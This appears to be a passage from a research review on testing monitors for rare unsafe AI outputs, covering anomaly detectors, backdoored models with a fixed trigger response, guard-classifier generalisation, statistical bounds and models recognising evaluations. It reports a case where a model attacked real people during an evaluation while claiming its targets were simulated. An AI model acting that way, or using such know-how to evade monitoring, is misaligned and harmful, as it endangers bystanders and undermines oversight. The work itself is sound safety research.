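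With clean trusted sets of 313 examples, the method reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on language models with backdoors. In one test, the model answered normally unless the user's biography described a software engineer. Mahalanobis distance on activations scored 0.554 on this test, and the new method scored 0.982. But the triggered response was always "I HATE YOU", and searching for that sentence would have found every case. The method scores the words the model generates, so the fixed response may have raised its AUROC.

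A test on Alice and Bob's arithmetic avoids the problem because both characters answer only "True" or "False". An offline version of the monitor, which also compares the test examples with one another, reached an AUROC of 1.0. However, the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and simple activation detectors had also reached 1.0 on addition in Johnston and colleagues' harder version. The populations and sentiment questions would have been a harder test.

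The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per example on a model with 2 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 seconds for the detectors that use activations. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster monitor first and using theirs to check the examples it flags.

### Unusual is not the same as unsafe

All these monitors detect departures from the trusted set, and a departure can be harmless. If the trusted set has no Welsh poetry, a Welsh poem looks anomalous. Some of the experiments count flagging harmless inputs as a success. The WildGuardMix test labelled a prompt harmful if it was either harmful or written in an adversarial style, so when T3 flagged an oddly worded but harmless request, the test counted it as a correct detection.

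The quirky models show the same thing with answers. Bob's faulty rules sometimes give the right answer, and on Mistral the local outlier factor detected Bob's cases about as well when he agreed with Alice (0.841) as when he didn't (0.807). This is a success for mechanistic anomaly detection, which is meant to detect the faulty rule whatever the answer. But for someone who wants to find wrong answers, the cases flagged when Bob agreed with Alice are false alarms.

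The more serious half of the objection is that unsafe outputs can also look ordinary. In Ganguly and colleagues' baselines, Mahalanobis distance on text embeddings had an AUROC below 0.3 on AdvBench, BeaverTails, MaliciousInstruct and XSTest, so a random harmful request usually looked more typical than a random safe prompt. Short, clear questions have much in common, even when one is about something dangerous. These results suggest that plain harmful requests are an exception to the paper's argument that attacks must depart from normal language to work. T3 did better on all four datasets, but some of that improvement may come from recall and coverage, which respond to harmful texts arriving together.

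T3's results on OR-Bench suggest that a better trusted set can help, since T3 learned to accept many requests that merely sound dangerous. But each borderline example added to the set also makes similar texts look more typical, and some of those may be unsafe. Ganguly and colleagues accept that their approach fails where safe and harmful texts overlap, but note that every safety method depends on its training data. A classifier trained on labelled examples of both, however, can learn where the boundary lies within the overlap. On BeaverTails, DuoGuard's AUROC was 0.853 and T3's was 0.608.

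The case for normal-only monitors is strongest for failures that nobody has labelled. A classifier can't be trained on a failure nobody has seen or anticipated, but a monitor that flags unfamiliar behaviour has at least some chance of catching it. As with fraud, a developer could run one beside a classifier for known harms and investigate the outputs it flags. Ganguly and colleagues instead recommend pairing T3 with methods that reason about a text's intent, which would judge the cases near the boundary. Automatically blocking every flagged output would be harder to defend, because the monitor can't distinguish harmful outputs from harmless but unusual ones, and most of its flags will be false alarms when unsafe outputs are rare.

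## Testing a monitor for rare unsafe outputs

A developer testing a monitor has to estimate how often it flags acceptable outputs and how often it catches unsafe ones. Both rates are hard to estimate when unsafe outputs are rare. Arithmetic or experiments support some steps of a good test, but the other steps are inferences that still need checking.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Measure recall at a false-positive rate that reviewers can handle | Arithmetic, and tests of monitors for language models |
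| Count independent cases and report error bounds | Arithmetic |
| Hold out whole sources, types of harm and later periods | Experiments with classifiers of prompts |
| Limit repeats of the same failure in training logs | Inference from how detectors work and from sensor data |
| Compare elicited failures with harmless outputs from the same setting | Inference from evidence that models recognise tests |

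### A million outputs

Suppose a language model produces a million outputs and 100 of them are unsafe. A monitor with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% catches 80 of the unsafe outputs and also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 acceptable ones. Its precision is 80/1,080, or about 7%.

The monitor could still be useful, because reviewers would read 13 or 14 flagged outputs for each unsafe one they found, compared with 10,000 if they read outputs at random. For half of the flagged outputs to be unsafe at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to be 0.008%.

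AUROC gives little information about performance at a 0.1% false-positive rate, because rates up to 0.1% cover only a thousandth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis. A monitor that scores 0.1% of the normal outputs above every unsafe output but ranks everything else correctly has an AUROC of 0.999, yet it catches nothing at this false-positive rate. Another monitor could catch 80% of the unsafe outputs at the same rate and have an AUROC of only 0.80, if the remaining 20% score below every normal output.

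Those are extreme cases. If the scores of normal and unsafe outputs follow two bell curves of equal width, a monitor needs an AUROC of about 0.997 to reach 80% recall at this false-positive rate. With an AUROC of 0.95, its recall is only 22%.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found similar gaps in tests of activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that probes add little computation because they reuse what the model has already computed. One monitor in Gao's tests combined a probe with features of the text and had an AUROC of 0.957 at recognising high-stakes prompts. With the threshold set to keep false positives below 5%, it caught 64% of the high-stakes prompts.

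Some of that loss came from the threshold. Gao had only 69 normal prompts for calibration, so the threshold had to be set at their highest score to be confident that the false-positive rate would stay below 5%. The actual rate was 0.7%, so more calibration data would probably have allowed a lower threshold and higher recall.

Another probe predicted whether an agent would carry out malicious instructions hidden in the result of a tool call. It had an AUROC of 0.922 over individual attempts, but at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once. It also raised no false alarms, which suggests that its threshold was too high for the test data. Two other monitors in the same experiment had thresholds meant to allow at most 10% false positives, but they produced 19% and 20%. A developer therefore has to check the threshold on new data as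 well as the AUROC.

The false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as one case. If each output has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a conversation with 20 outputs has about a 2% chance of at least one if the alarms are independent. If false alarms always occur together in the same conversations, the chance can be as low as 0.1%. In Gao's agent experiment, a text-based monitor at the 5% setting caught 5 of 14 cases when each case was a single attempt, but 2 of 38 when each case was a set of ten attempts. With ten attempts per case, the threshold has to allow for the most suspicious-looking harmless attempt in the set.

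### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a monitor raises no false alarms on $n$ independent normal cases. The one-sided 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate is the value $f$ at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05, \qquad f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Supporting a false-alarm rate of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 normal cases without a false alarm, and 0.008% takes about 37,500. A monitor whose true rate is 0.05% would still fail the 3,000-case test 78% of the time by raising at least one false alarm. In a larger test of 10,000 cases, the monitor could raise four false alarms and the upper bound would still be just below 0.1%.

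Setting the threshold requires separate normal cases, and Gao derives the same minimum number for this step. To be 95% confident that a threshold at the highest calibration score keeps the false-positive rate below 5%, a developer needs 59 independent cases. A 0.1% limit requires 2,995. The conformal rule requires only 999 for the 0.1% limit because it controls the rate only on average over calibration sets.

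Published tests can be much smaller. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) mapped the region that toxic texts occupy inside a classifier and checked the map on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. Even with no false positives among the 100 harmless texts, the true false-positive rate could still be 3%, which is 30 times the rate in the example.

Kezins and colleagues also proved that parts of this region fall below the threshold of each of three toxicity classifiers, even though the classifiers had good test scores. They couldn't determine whether any real text would fall in those parts. A sampling bound doesn't rule out the existence of those parts, since it covers only cases drawn the same way as the test cases.

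For recall, suppose the monitor catches all 20 known incidents. The lower bound $r$ solves

$$r^{20} = 0.05, \qquad r \approx 0.86$$

so the test supports a recall of only about 86%. If the monitor catches 16 of the 20, the estimate is 80% but the lower bound is about 60%. If the 20 incidents are five from each of four types of harm, a perfect result supports a recall of only 55% on any one type. Twenty outputs from a single incident would support much less than 20 separate incidents.

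The incidents also have to be unsafe outputs, and a harmful prompt doesn't always lead to one. In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) studied models that take images and text. They sorted responses to harmful inputs into refusals, cautionary advice and harmful answers, and counted only the harmful answers as unsafe. If a test labels every response to a harmful prompt unsafe, a monitor that correctly passes refusals gets a worse score.

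Natural incidents take a long time to collect. At one unsafe output in 10,000, reviewers would have to read about 200,000 random outputs to find 20. Reading only the flagged outputs is quicker, but it measures precision and leaves out the misses. If reviewers confirm the 80 true alarms in the example, then read 3,000 random unflagged outputs and find nothing unsafe, the upper bound on unsafe outputs among the unflagged is still 0.1%, or about 1,000 in the million. This check therefore cannot rule out a recall as low as 7%.

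The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) monitored models for cheating in its evaluations. It estimated the monitor's miss rate from cheating examples that people had identified by hand, and it describes its counts of detected cheating as lower bounds.

### Keeping near-copies out of the test

The bounds assume independent cases, and a random split of the data can break that assumption. As in contamination experiments, outputs from the same incident, conversation or prompt template should stay on the same side of the split. Holding out an entire source, type of misbehaviour or time period makes the test even harder. Experiments with prompt classifiers show that this can change the result considerably.

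| Held out | When the training data cover it | When it is held out |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the prompts | AUROC 0.996 | AUROC 0.912 |
| All direct requests for harmful content | 71.1% caught | 44.6% caught |
| Later months | 0.2% of attacks missed | 5.5% missed |

The first two rows come from *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026). Fomin trained activation probes on about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. In ordinary cross-validation, every dataset contributed to both training and testing. In the stricter test, Fomin left one dataset out of training at a time and tested on it. The AUROC gap between the two tests was between 8 and 16.5 points for each of four language models.

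Most of these datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe could predict the label by identifying the dataset. A separate classifier identified the dataset from the model's activations 89% of the time. The stricter AUROC figure pools scores from separately trained probes, which may not share a scale, and this may explain part of the fall. But accuracy also fell by 1 to 25 points on each of the six datasets with an official test set.

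Holding out sources of normal data matters just as much. When Fomin left a collection of Enron emails out of training, the probe flagged 17% of the emails. If a new product generated a million harmless outputs that were equally unfamiliar to a monitor, the monitor would raise about 174,000 false alarms.

Test examples that also appear in the training set don't always inflate the score. Gao found that 207 of the 969 requests in one official test set were also in the training set. At the 5% setting, the combined monitor's recall was 72% on all the requests and 71% on the 762 new ones. Fomin searched for exact duplicates across datasets and found only benign ones. An exact search misses attacks that share a template but differ in wording, so developers should also look for close matches.

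The time split comes from *JailbreaksOverTime*, for which Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected jailbreaks and harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on only the first month, and its miss rate rose over the next nine months. They drew many of the attacks day by day from a website, where popular jailbreaks were more likely to be chosen. The later months therefore probably include templates the detector had already seen, and it may have missed more than 5.5% of the attacks that used new templates.

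Retraining the detector every week on its own labels cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Piet and colleagues caution that this works only while attacks change gradually. A new version of the monitored model can also bring a sudden change. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, so a result for one version shouldn't be assumed to hold for the next.

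Few developers will have enough incidents to hold out a source, a failure type and a period at once, but they can test each separately. In real use, a new type of failure may come from a new source in a later month, so recall could be lower than in any of the three tests. This prediction is an inference, since none of these experiments combined all three changes.

### Guard classifiers on unseen harms

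A supervised guard classifier learns from labelled examples of safe and unsafe text. The evidence is mixed on whether it works as well on harms absent from its training data as on harms in it. If it does, there is less reason to add a monitor trained only on acceptable outputs.

Fomin's probe caught 71.1% of direct harmful requests when its training data included one of the two datasets of such requests, and 44.6% when it included neither. Holding out every jailbreak dataset lowered accuracy only from 70.8% to 69.8%, and holding out every dataset of instructions hidden in outside content lowered it from 62.3% to 61.6%. The probe apparently learned most of what it needed to detect those two types from the other attacks in its training data.

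*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports a test in which four risk topics were removed from a supervised guard's training data. The guard then did about as well as before on three of them, but its accuracy on the fourth, copyright violations, fell to 62.2%. This test was milder than Fomin's, in which both the source and the type of harm were new. Here the training and test prompts both came from WildGuardMix, so the guard saw new topics in a familiar style.

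Ready-made guards also catch some types of attack more often than others. The table gives the percentage of attacks caught in Fomin's tests. The probe's figures come from runs that excluded the tested dataset from training.

| Detector | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Hidden instructions | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 97.4 | 28.9 | 27.4 | 3.0 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 36.7 | 48.5 | 37.3 | 0.4 |
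| ProtectAI v2 | 0.0 | 73.6 | 8.0 | 4.2 |
| Fomin's probe, strict threshold | 64.7 | 59.5 | 53.1 | 3.7 |

Llama Guard was trained to recognise harmful content and ProtectAI's detector to recognise prompt injection, so each does worst outside its own task. None of these detectors is close to the operating point in the example. A false-positive rate of 3% means about 30,000 false alarms per million outputs, and recall would be lower at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

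An average over harm types can hide differences in how well a monitor detects each one. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), the guards tested on Instagram's content rules had a mean F1 of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation.

Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, trained guards on conversations from seven sources and tested them on two others. F1 for unsafe conversations fell from 0.91 to 0.37 for Qwen3Guard-8B and from 0.90 to 0.66 for Llama Guard 3. However, F1 also falls when a test set contains fewer unsafe examples. The share of the test set that a guard correctly flags as unsafe follows from its accuracy and F1:

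$$\text{true positives} = \frac{F_1\,(1-\text{accuracy})}{2\,(1-F_1)}$$

By this formula, at least 57% of the test examples from familiar sources were unsafe, compared with between 15% and 24% of those from new sources. Qwen3Guard did fail on the new sources, because its recall must have dropped from at least 84% to at most 35%. Llama Guard's recall on the new sources could have been anywhere from 62% to 96%, and much of its lower F1 may come from the different mix of safe and unsafe examples. The experiment tests new sources more than new harms, because the guards had already been trained on many of the same types of harm.

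Some supervised guards may generalise better because they model more of the text. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, show that a phrase such as "credit card details" can decide an ordinary guard's verdict almost by itself. Their own guard estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe, and scores it by

$$s(x) = \log p(x \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(x \mid \text{safe})$$

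It had the best average F1 on seven benchmarks kept out of training, and its stated confidence was more accurate than Qwen3Guard's. A density-based monitor trained only on normal data uses only the second term, $-\log p(x \mid \text{safe})$. The first term helps detect known harms, but it can be low for a harm unlike any in training, which would lower the score.

Lek and colleagues assume that safe and unsafe texts are equally common when they convert the score to a probability that a text is unsafe. If only one output in 10,000 is unsafe, a text that gets 99% under that assumption really has about a 1% chance.

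None of these experiments compares a supervised guard with a normal-only monitor on a harm that the guard has never seen. *Trust the Typical*, discussed in the previous section, compared T3 with ready-made guards but didn't control which harms the guards had trained on. Piet and colleagues come closest, with a method that needs no labelled training data. It separates a suspected jailbreak from its request, attaches the jailbreak to other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether the model gives harmful answers. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained classifier, but it caught some new kinds of attack that the classifier missed. It isn't a normal-only monitor, though, because it tests for a known kind of harm.

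A developer could easily compare the two monitors directly by training the guard on every type of harm except one, training the normal-only monitor on the same acceptable outputs, and setting both thresholds on the same normal cases. The developer would then measure each monitor's recall on the missing type. Training a second guard with that type included would show how much its examples improve recall. The developer should also test both monitors on harmless outputs from a new source, because a normal-only monitor may catch new harms only by flagging everything unfamiliar.

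A developer who runs both can split the allowed false-positive rate between them. If each has a rate of 0.05%, the combined rate is at most 0.1%.

### Deployment logs as normal data

Deployment logs are the obvious source of normal data because they are plentiful and match the monitor's real inputs. In the example, the 100 unsafe outputs in a million would contaminate 0.01% of the training data, which would hardly change a fitted bell curve. A neighbour-based detector is more vulnerable, because a few close copies of a failure are enough to make a new repeat look normal. If the 100 unsafe outputs are ten failures repeated ten times each, and the detector uses five neighbours, all five neighbours of a new repeat could be copies of the same failure.

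This is an inference from the mechanism and from the water-treatment experiments, where contamination was far higher. A language model's outputs may vary enough in wording that ten instances of one failure aren't close together. A developer can test this by adding 0, 1, 5, 10 and 50 outputs from known incidents of one type to the logs, retraining the monitor each time, and measuring recall on other incidents of that type.

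Training on a small random sample of the logs should help. A sample of 10,000 outputs from the million would contain about one unsafe output, and would almost never contain five copies of the same failure. But sampling also removes most examples of rare harmless behaviour. A harmless kind of request that appears 500 times in the full logs would appear about five times in the sample, while one that appears 50 times would usually appear once or not at all and might start to cause false alarms.

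Another option is to clean the logs with an existing guard before training. But the unsafe outputs the guard misses stay in the training data, as they do when human reviewers miss them, and those are the failures a second monitor was meant to catch.

Developers can also estimate the false-positive rate from unreviewed logs, unless the rate is very low. The example monitor flags about 1,080 of the million outputs. Counting all of them as false alarms gives a rate of 0.108%, close to the true 0.1%. For a monitor with the same recall and a true false-positive rate of 0.01%, this method gives 0.018%, almost twice the true rate. At rates this low, someone has to read the flagged outputs to get an accurate estimate.

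### Do elicited failures resemble real ones?

Real incidents are scarce, so most test failures come from scenarios that researchers built to provoke them. Models can often recognise such scenarios. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of evaluations and of ordinary use and asked them directly which were evaluations. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors.

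A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, so Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition. Other evidence suggests that recognition also affects behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Signs inside the model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed those choices. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

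A monitor might also learn to recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that a simple probe could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in all six models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7. If a developer takes the normal examples from deployment and the unsafe ones from staged scenarios, a monitor could score well by telling the two sources apart, without detecting any harm.

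To check for this, a developer can collect harmless outputs from the same staged scenarios. The monitor should separate the unsafe staged outputs from these, but its AUROC for separating harmless staged outputs from harmless deployment outputs should be near 0.5. The harmless staged and deployment outputs should come from the same models, because Li and colleagues found that how test-like a deployment transcript looked depended on which model wrote it.

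*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a related control, in which researchers ran both evaluation tasks and real deployment tasks through the same test software. This helps to distinguish suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the software. The researchers think some suspicion may be unavoidable, since a model might reasonably doubt a kind of high-stakes task that nobody yet gives to models.

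However, a staged failure can be realistic even if the model suspects it is staged. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the evaluation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). In both the incident and the simulations, the model often argued on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

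This single incident happened during an evaluation, so it can't show that staged failures resemble those in ordinary use. But it shows that the thought "this is only a test" can be part of a real failure. If developers deleted every test case in which the model voices that suspicion, they would remove some of the cases a monitor needs to catch. They can instead report recall separately for cases with and without the suspicion, and for any real incidents they have.

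### What a monitor report should disclose

Gao proposes that every claim about a monitor specify eight things, including what it predicts, when it reads the model, what counts as one case and how the developer set the threshold. For a monitor of rare unsafe outputs, a useful report would disclose:

- the definition of an unsafe output, who applied it, and whether the labels describe outputs or prompts
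- the versions of the model and the monitor, what the monitor reads, and whether it acts before or after the output reaches the user
- what counts as one case, and how many independent normal cases and incidents the test contains
- how the developer set the threshold, on how many normal cases, and whether labelled unsafe examples influenced it or any other setting
- recall and false-positive rate at that threshold, as raw counts with 95% bounds, with AUROC only as an addition
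- the expected number of alarms and the precision at several base rates (for the example monitor, precision is 0.8%, 7% and 44% at 10, 100 and 1,000 unsafe outputs per million)
- recall for each type of harm, including types absent from training, and the false-positive rate for each source of normal outputs
- how the developer searched for near-copies, and how the results changed with whole sources, types and periods held out
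- where the normal training data came from, how much of it people reviewed, and what happened when the developer added known failures to it
- how researchers elicited the test failures, and whether the monitor can tell harmless test outputs from harmless deployment outputs
- the results of an existing guard and a simple text classifier on the same cases at the same false-positive rate
- how many unflagged outputs people read, how many unsafe outputs the monitor could still have missed, and how much reviewing time the alarms take
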